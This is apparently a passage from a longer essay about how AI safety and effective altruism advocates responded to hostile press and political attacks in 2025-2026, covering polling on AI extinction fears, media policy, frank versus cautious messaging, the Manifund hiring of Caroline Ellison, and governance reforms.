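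Wording matters at least as much in questions about extinction. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll from mid-September 2026, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who thought this almost certain. In an ABC News poll the next month, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Larger shares saw a high risk of hacking or lost jobs.

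The calls for a slower pace reached people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about them, and 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). But these figures don't prove that the mockery failed, because nobody knows what they would have been without it. AI agents had hacked a company and researchers had resigned in protest, so perhaps 70 per cent would have wanted a slowdown if Trump had not called the danger a hoax.

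Other polling could be used to argue that the attacks worked. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that favourable opinion of AI rose from 42 per cent in September to 46 per cent in early October, while unfavourable opinion fell from 51 to 45 per cent. The administration's campaign against effective altruism came between the two surveys, but so did the White House agreement with AI companies, which may have reassured people.

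The partisan gap was also wider in the October poll than in the Politico poll. In the Politico poll, 34 per cent of people on the right and 43 per cent on the left saw a significant risk or near-certainty that AI would destroy humanity. In the October poll, 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. The gap may have widened because Republicans believed Trump, or it may only look wider because the second poll asked a different question and classified respondents differently.

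Growing public concern can also prompt attacks, because officials have more reason to attack a movement when the public is starting to agree with it. Ridicule and concern could therefore rise together even if each insult made a few people less concerned. A better test would compare changes in American opinion with changes somewhere the attacks got less attention. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. A new British survey, together with Americans' answers to the same question before and after the September campaign, would be better evidence than either country's figures alone.

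Ridicule might also mostly affect people whom national polls barely count, such as a congressional aide who decides not to return a call or a student who decides AI safety would look strange on her CV. The compilation of surveys on FTX mentions claims that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by the scandal, but gives no figures. A few hundred interviews with aides, officials and young researchers would probably tell us more about the effects of hostile coverage than another national poll.

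## How advocates have responded

Nobody can set a press policy for the AI safety community, because it has no leader and no spokesperson. In Khaleej Times, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, calls this a good thing for effective altruism, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Members have therefore tried several policies at once, and these conflict. For example, a researcher who tells a reporter that AI will probably kill everyone makes it harder for a colleague to sound moderate to a senator.

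### Talking to reporters, or not

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the main reason for caution in a 2017 article about what it called fidelity. It argued that complicated ideas lose their qualifications when they are reduced to headlines, and that people who see the distorted version first may never look at the original. On this view, a long conversation with one student does more good than a short mention in a newspaper with a million readers.

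Some people avoid only particular reporters. In January 2020, when Cade Metz was contacting people who worked on AI risk, one of them read his earlier articles, decided that he often misunderstood his subject, and advised colleagues not to talk to him. This was months before the quarrel over Slate Star Codex, so it wasn't the reason for the advice. This person later cited a 2018 sentence in which Metz found it remarkable that Elon Musk should praise the lives self-driving cars could save after warning so often that AI is dangerous. A person can consistently expect self-driving software to do good and software smarter than any human to do terrible harm. Another member of the community, though, asked people who were furious with Metz to consider whether loyalty to their friends was clouding their judgement.

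Scott Aaronson spent many hours helping Metz and disliked the result, so cooperation doesn't guarantee a fair article. But wariness has drawbacks too. When the British science journalist Tom Chivers was writing *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a book about the rationalists, Scott Alexander was stand-offish with him and Eliezer Yudkowsky was wary. Chivers didn't hold it against them, and said that suspicion of journalists is probably a wise starting point. He thought many rationalists lack a social filter, say whatever seems true to them, get angry reactions, and come to expect the same from reporters. He could write the book largely because one rationalist, Paul Crowley, helped and guided him.

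Chivers had already reviewed Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2014, and some rationalists had emailed him because he seemed to have understood it. He was not a convert. He called his subjects a group of "truth-seekers and weirdos" and gave his own money to malaria and deworming charities instead of AI safety. A reporter's earlier writing on the subject is probably a better guide to whether to talk to them than how friendly they seem.

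The usual objection to silence is that opponents will tell the story instead. After Politico's 2023 article on fellows in Congress, members of EA's forum complained that basic research would have turned up the community's arguments. But when one of them searched for "effective altruism AI", the first result was a very critical article in *Wired*, and most of the other results from well-known outlets were sceptical or hostile. Another member pointed out that the thousands of posts explaining the danger were full of jargon and assumed that readers already accepted the premises.

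Guides for people in the community tend to recommend something between silence and openness. They suggest that, before an interview, people find out what the reporter has written, agree on what may appear under their name, and ask to check quotations. This protects them from misquotation but does nothing about framing, which upset Alexander's readers most.

AI companies have a stricter version of the same policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, discusses interviews about extinction that the research group Palisade recorded with people from the leading laboratories, most of them former employees. He says that current employees, especially at Anthropic, face pressure from colleagues not to speak and sometimes lack permission. He takes this as evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would let its staff talk. It is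 some evidence, but a company running a publicity campaign would also want to control who speaks for it.

### Answering the charges

Alexander published the best-known rebuttal, "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism", in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. He complained that people on social media seemed to think effective altruists had done nothing but support Sam Bankman-Fried and bungle the attempt to remove Altman. He responded by listing the movement's achievements, including about 200,000 lives saved, better conditions for hundreds of millions of hens, and much of the early research on making AI safe.

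One reader predicted in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that the list would leave many people unpersuaded because they shared a common view, "I liked EA when it was about effective charity", and disliked the turn towards AI. Alexander had answered the accusation that the movement does no good. Somebody who admires the malaria nets but thinks the fear of AI is silly can agree with nearly all of his list without changing their mind. The essay also appeared on a blog whose subscribers mostly liked him already.

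Peter Singer's reply to the Trump administration in October 2026 has the same weakness, and adds an argument from popularity. Singer contrasts Trump's net approval rating of −26 points with effective altruism's majority support among people familiar with its ideas. Very few people are familiar with those ideas, and people who choose to learn about a movement are more likely to be inclined to like it. Neither figure would show that the administration was wrong about the movement.

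Abi Olvera tried a different defence that autumn in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026). Olvera, who discovered the movement while working as a diplomat in west Africa, argued that the public judges it by its "loudest minority". She pointed to its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, and said that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill us all. This is accurate, and useful to readers who had confused the movement with one of its opinions. But it defends effective altruism partly by distancing the movement from the people under attack, who do believe AI will kill us all.

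Advocates can reach more readers when someone else publishes their reply. In late 2025, after GPT-5's disappointing release, *MIT Technology Review* published Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety. According to Obsolete, most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the delay hardly mattered, because even a 30-year wait would justify having many people work on the problem. Readers therefore saw the advocates admit that their views had changed before explaining why they were still worried. Such admissions help with sceptical readers, who otherwise can't tell whether any evidence would persuade an advocate.

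### Keeping or dropping the name

According to The Standard, Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism (EA), but this hasn't helped him much with his critics. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a message reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on the EA forum. He also called the philosophy "defective altruism". Left-wing critics didn't believe Amodei either. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, describes the company as "basically an EA organization" and Amodei as one of the very first effective altruists.

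If Amodei doesn't accept the movement's ideas, he is right to say so, however reporters interpret it. People can also take part in a movement when they are young and later leave. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether someone has left or is hiding their involvement, particularly when that person still works with, lives near or is related to so many members. A fuller account of which ideas he once held, which he gave up and why would be more convincing than a bare denial, though it would also give reporters more to write about.

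Many less famous people call themselves "EA-adjacent". The standard explanation is that the name became embarrassing after FTX. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) agrees that embarrassment is part of it but thinks many experienced members no longer recognise their values in the movement. hbesceli, who worked at CEA for about six years in two periods until March 2026, knows no long-standing members who belong to a local group and only a handful who are active on the forum. This is a poor sample, but long-standing members are the right people to ask because new members have no reason to be embarrassed.

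The label also creates a collective problem. A respectable person who drops it gains a little, because people are less likely to ask her about Bankman-Fried. But this leaves fewer respectable people using the label, which makes it slightly worse for everyone who keeps it. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that effective altruists have something like a civic duty to stay involved and say so. hbesceli doubts this, because the movement's organisers have put more effort into steering people towards particular jobs than into building something its older members would want to belong to.

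CEA decided to defend the name "effective altruism". It wrote in its strategy that "we've let critics define us and lost ground in public discourse", and called for "honest and positive messaging" from people who share the movement's principles. Zachary Robinson, its head, has been building a communications team with help from consultants. He admitted on the forum that very few people both understand the movement's values and have experience rescuing a damaged brand.

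The attacks of September 2026 did not change this policy. In the interview that Khaleej Times carried on 9 November, Robinson called the scrutiny a chance to open up instead of retreating, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He accepted some responsibility for the confusion, saying the movement's ideas are so strange that people sometimes misunderstand them in good faith. He said the movement was "on an up" and mentioned attendance at its New York conference that October. One attendee, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes, said the emphasis on AI had put him off at first and that he had been "totally wrong about it".

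Numbers like these have already been useful to CEA. Early in 2025, a journalist told the organisation that they wanted to report that effective altruism wasn't dead, but had no data to support it. A year later, CEA wrote that it now had "receipts". hbesceli objects that growth is the wrong thing to measure, because a movement can gain members while losing the habit of asking hard questions. In the same post, hbesceli criticises the phrase "honest and positive" because it gives no guidance about true facts that aren't positive. A charity can easily answer this objection if it reports its failures as prominently as its successes, but communications departments rarely get praise for publishing failures.

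Others want to promote the ideas without vouching for the people who hold them. Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, compares effective altruism to the philosophy of W. V. Quine, which someone can recommend without promising that any particular admirer of Quine is safe or professional. This is sensible for an individual writer, but it can't be a policy for an organisation that runs conferences and careers programmes, because the students it attracts will meet people there. Reardon is taking the opposite approach with a new project to revive local EA groups under their own name, and remembers 2022 as a year when the press was kind and the movement's rise seemed unstoppable. FTX collapsed that same year, so some of the favourable coverage was undeserved.

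### Sounding respectable or saying it plainly

People who fear AI have long disagreed about how frightened to sound in public. Some favor restraint because they think officials ignore anyone who sounds like a crank. They would rather talk about testing and reporting rules now and keep some influence for later. Others argue for frankness, saying that people can't respond to a danger nobody has told them about and that listeners notice when an expert is holding something back.

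Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose to state its views frankly. In 2024 it announced that its main aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz reports that the book persuaded Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. He also quotes Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, as saying that he arranged to meet one representative in Washington in the autumn of 2026 and at least six members of Congress came by, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?"

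Mowshowitz, who sympathizes with the cause, concludes that "Eliezer Yudkowsky's methods work". But the meeting came after AI agents had hacked a company and Jacob Coxon had resigned, and polling that Mowshowitz cites suggests that events were mainly responsible for the increased attention to AI. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week, long after the book came out, as in the whole year before, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. The book may have given Casar a way to understand the news when it arrived, and made Soares the person to call. That would be a real benefit of speaking frankly early, but it depended on something alarming happening.

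In November 2026 MIRI took the message to a wider public, with a video that it plans to show in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Its chief executive complained that nobody had asked ordinary people whether they accept the dangers of the companies' race. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but criticized the video for never explaining what superintelligence is. Viewers could confuse it, rcc argued, with the Trump administration's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. rcc also objected that the video makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, without giving any reason to think that AI would cause it. Another user replied that many people have already heard the idea and distrust the companies. Neither had any data on viewers, and a test screening for a few hundred people could probably settle the disagreement.

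The most bitter quarrel is about whether speaking cautiously did harm. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote on X that effective altruists had damaged the debate by being too strategic. He argued, roughly, that society relies on specialists to blurt out what they think, and that when they choose their words to protect their future influence, others can no longer tell how worried they are. He added that in ordinary engineering, builders have to show that a bridge is safe, whereas Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy asked sceptics to prove that AI could not be controlled. He also said that when his colleagues explained the danger to ordinary people, most reacted more sensibly than effective altruists did.

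Alexander replied that the people Bensinger seemed to have in mind had not hidden their fears. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had written on his own blog that he put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and had said that if everyone agreed with him "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had publicly given a figure of 25 per cent. Alexander then criticised MIRI in turn, saying that in its early years it had talked so openly about the power of superintelligence that it helped DeepMind find investors and got Altman and Musk interested in AI. MIRI had also warned them that superintelligence might destroy the world, but he thought investors had paid less attention to that. He also said MIRI's manner had put off people who later took the danger seriously when somebody else explained it.

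A third participant, who talks regularly to the people who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy, thought both men were confused. They said that Amodei sounds calmer than Yudkowsky because he really is less worried that AI will take over, and that most of his audience has never heard of MIRI. They granted that some effective altruists equivocate about their beliefs.

This last explanation deserves more attention than it got, because a person who believes the risk is 25 per cent and says so is as frank as one who believes it is 95 per cent and says so. To show that somebody softened a message, a critic needs evidence of what that person said in private, and Bensinger's post offered none. His general worry is still reasonable, since the reader of a carefully worded policy paper can't see how much its author left out.

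In 2023 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, said many EA institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies. Grant records could show whether such campaigns went unfunded, but not why, and funders might have thought they would fail. If she was right about the reason, this caution meant that for several years the funders with the most money to spend on AI risk would have supported almost every response to it except asking the companies to stop.

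### Salamon's distinction and the Manifund affair

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued in a 2021 LessWrong post that "PR" is corrosive but "reputation" is not. By PR she meant managing impressions, which requires imagining how all sorts of people might react and steering around every bad reaction. In her view, this never ends and gradually makes it hard to think. A good reputation, in the old sense of a good name, comes from meeting standards that people can check for themselves, such as telling the truth and keeping one's word.

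hbesceli draws a similar line about FTX. If the collapse damaged effective altruism's brand, the remedy is better communication. If it showed that people had trusted the movement's leaders too much, the remedy is to become more trustworthy, for example through better governance and more openness.

An announcement in September 2026 was a good test of Salamon's distinction. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), the head of Manifund, a small charity that helps donors fund projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison. She had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. She began a trial period at Manifund on 13 July and a permanent job on 10 August, and for those two months she published work and helped users under the name "Carol".

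Austin Chen, who hired Ellison, said he believed in redemption and felt a debt to FTX's charitable fund, which had paid for the conference where he met his wife. Ellison had already built a tool that found mistakes in Manifund's records, some worth six figures. Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception" but still thought it had been right to use a pseudonym, since famous people often work under other names. Ellison said she hadn't wanted a public announcement if she might lose the job a month later.

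Many of the angry replies were about how the decision would look. Cate Hall wrote that it would probably harm the reputation of Manifund and of "all sorts of EA orgs". She was right about that. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reported that Chen was soon wondering aloud whether the hire could force Manifund to close. In November Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used a photograph of Ellison to illustrate an attack on the movement's finances, though its caption mentioned "considerable uproar" over the appointment.

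But an argument about headlines would count just as strongly against hiring a woman who had been wrongly convicted. It would also have justified the pseudonym, which kept the story out of the press for two months. Salamon's other standard is whether Manifund treated people honestly. Donors and users dealt with someone who had access to financial records, and they didn't know that a court had recently convicted her of fraud. Most of them would have wanted to know. Novelists also use pen names, but they don't ask readers to trust them with money. If Chen had announced the appointment in July, the headlines would have been just as bad, but nobody could have accused him of misleading them.

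The honesty standard doesn't settle whether Chen should have hired Ellison. Another commenter, Electrace, asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else, since most of Chen's reasons were personal. Robinson argued that people have to earn back trust from those they harmed, and that Ellison had moved much too fast from prison to a role with influence over charitable money. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA "regardless of any reputational considerations". CEA stopped giving Manifund a platform at its events.

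Robinson's rule passes Salamon's test, because it would apply even if no reporter ever heard about the appointment. But his statement also relies partly on appearances. He blames Ellison for taking a job that she should have known would hurt other people, and much of that hurt came from how the appointment looked. Chen's strongest answer, which good publicity alone would not have made possible, was to ask critics to judge Manifund's work from its accounts, source code and research, all of which are public.

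### Reforms, and who got credit for them

Effective altruists had invited criticism before the scandals. *Criticism of effective altruist causes*, a page on the movement's forum, lists the March 2022 announcement of a contest for critiques, made eight months before FTX collapsed. The contest went on to offer $100,000 in prizes. It was a sincere attempt to find mistakes, but people who enter a contest on a movement's own forum tend to share most of its assumptions. hbesceli approves of the contest but calls such measures patches on a system that discourages criticism.

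The collapse forced changes in how the main charities worked. *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* introduced new heads for the linked British and American charities that housed many of the movement's projects. The post also explained that "the Centre for Effective Altruism" had until recently been the name of both the team that runs the conferences and forum and the charities around it. Outsiders had evidently been right to complain that they couldn't tell who was responsible for what. The charities later decided to split up so that each project would have its own management.

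Robinson took over the American charity during the crisis and then moved to CEA. According to *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*, the search committee considered hundreds of people from inside and outside the organisation and marked dozens of work tests without knowing whose they were. The test results may well have justified its choice of an insider, but that choice can't have reassured anyone who thought the movement's problem was that a small group kept appointing one another. Robinson has since said that many EA organisations went too far in preferring people who shared their values to people with relevant experience.

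After *TIME* published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), a report on sexual misconduct, the charities hired a law firm to examine how they had handled complaints about the man who resigned from the British board. A later case at CEA showed that problems remained. In the autumn of 2024, an employee gave the personnel department a written complaint about a colleague, which disclosed that the colleague had been sexually assaulted. Several staff members read the complaint without questioning why it included this information. CEA began an investigation only after the colleague went to its legal team herself in August 2025.

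Robinson apologised to her publicly and included himself among those who had failed her. He wrote that she should never have had to push for an investigation, or suffer so much in doing so. The investigators recommended training, he wrote, but it would be naive to expect ordinary training to fix everything. The employee who wrote the complaint no longer works at CEA, which has a new personnel manager. The apology is evidence for what women had told *TIME* two years earlier, that complaints in the movement tended to lead to nothing unless the person harmed kept pressing.

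Advocates have acknowledged critics outside the movement less. Robinson said one lesson he took from FTX was that "we, as a community, extended trust too easily and too fast". Other people had said much the same before the collapse, but his statement mentions none of them. That may be an oversight, as the post was about something else. Still, if the movement wants outsiders to warn it about people like Bankman-Fried, it would do well to thank those who warned it about him.

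Insiders sometimes concede more to critics. hbesceli, who ran CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, now regrets that the programme judged groups mainly by whether a member had gone on to a job it considered important. The groups' organisers also gave members careers advice, so their funding could depend on what those members decided. This is a strong example for critics who say the movement recruits people instead of helping them think.

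Ben Landau-Taylor's hostile essay in *Palladium* got a mixed reception on LessWrong. The user who shared it there called it the best sociological account he had seen of a decade of efforts to reduce AI risk. Others marked individual sentences as "bad faith" or dismissed the whole article as lame. Several objected, fairly, that it hardly mentioned technical safety research, though many people want to slow AI down to allow more time for that research.

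### Replying in kind

Advocates have also sneered at their critics and attributed motives to them. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lovely that posts by two White House advisers were "deranged and/or dishonest", and Alexander called Steven Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable. Johnston wrote that some newspaper articles attacking people who warn about AI look as if someone may have planted them. Critics suspect something similar about Coxon's resignation, and both suspicions need the same sort of evidence.

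Some people openly defend discounting criticism because of who makes it. *Lauren's Shortform* argues that viewers should be sceptical of the whole of a critic's video, which it says idolises Mao Zedong, instead of starting "a polite research project" to separate its good points from its poor ones. The post accepts that the critic's politics don't decide whether a particular criticism is correct. Its advice is reasonable for someone with ten minutes to spare who would otherwise have to take the critic's word. It also closely resembles how Metz treated Slate Star Codex, which most of the forum's readers thought was unfair.

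An essay on the same forum accuses anyone who attacks effective altruism without good grounds of reckless disregard for life. It argues that if a critic talks someone out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's recommended charities, about ten more people will die each year, which assumes that saving a life costs about $5,000. The essay exempts critics who have good reason to think the alternative would be better, an important exception because nearly every critic thinks it would be. The argument also hardly applies to critics who object only to the movement's views on AI and are happy for people to keep buying malaria nets.

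In the forum's discussion of Politico's article, one user who generally favoured dismissing sneers made an exception for its account of the grant-maker's ties to Anthropic, including the investment and the marriage. The user believed the funders had tried hard not to use the fellows for their own benefit, but said that people who trusted the funders less were not arguing in bad faith.
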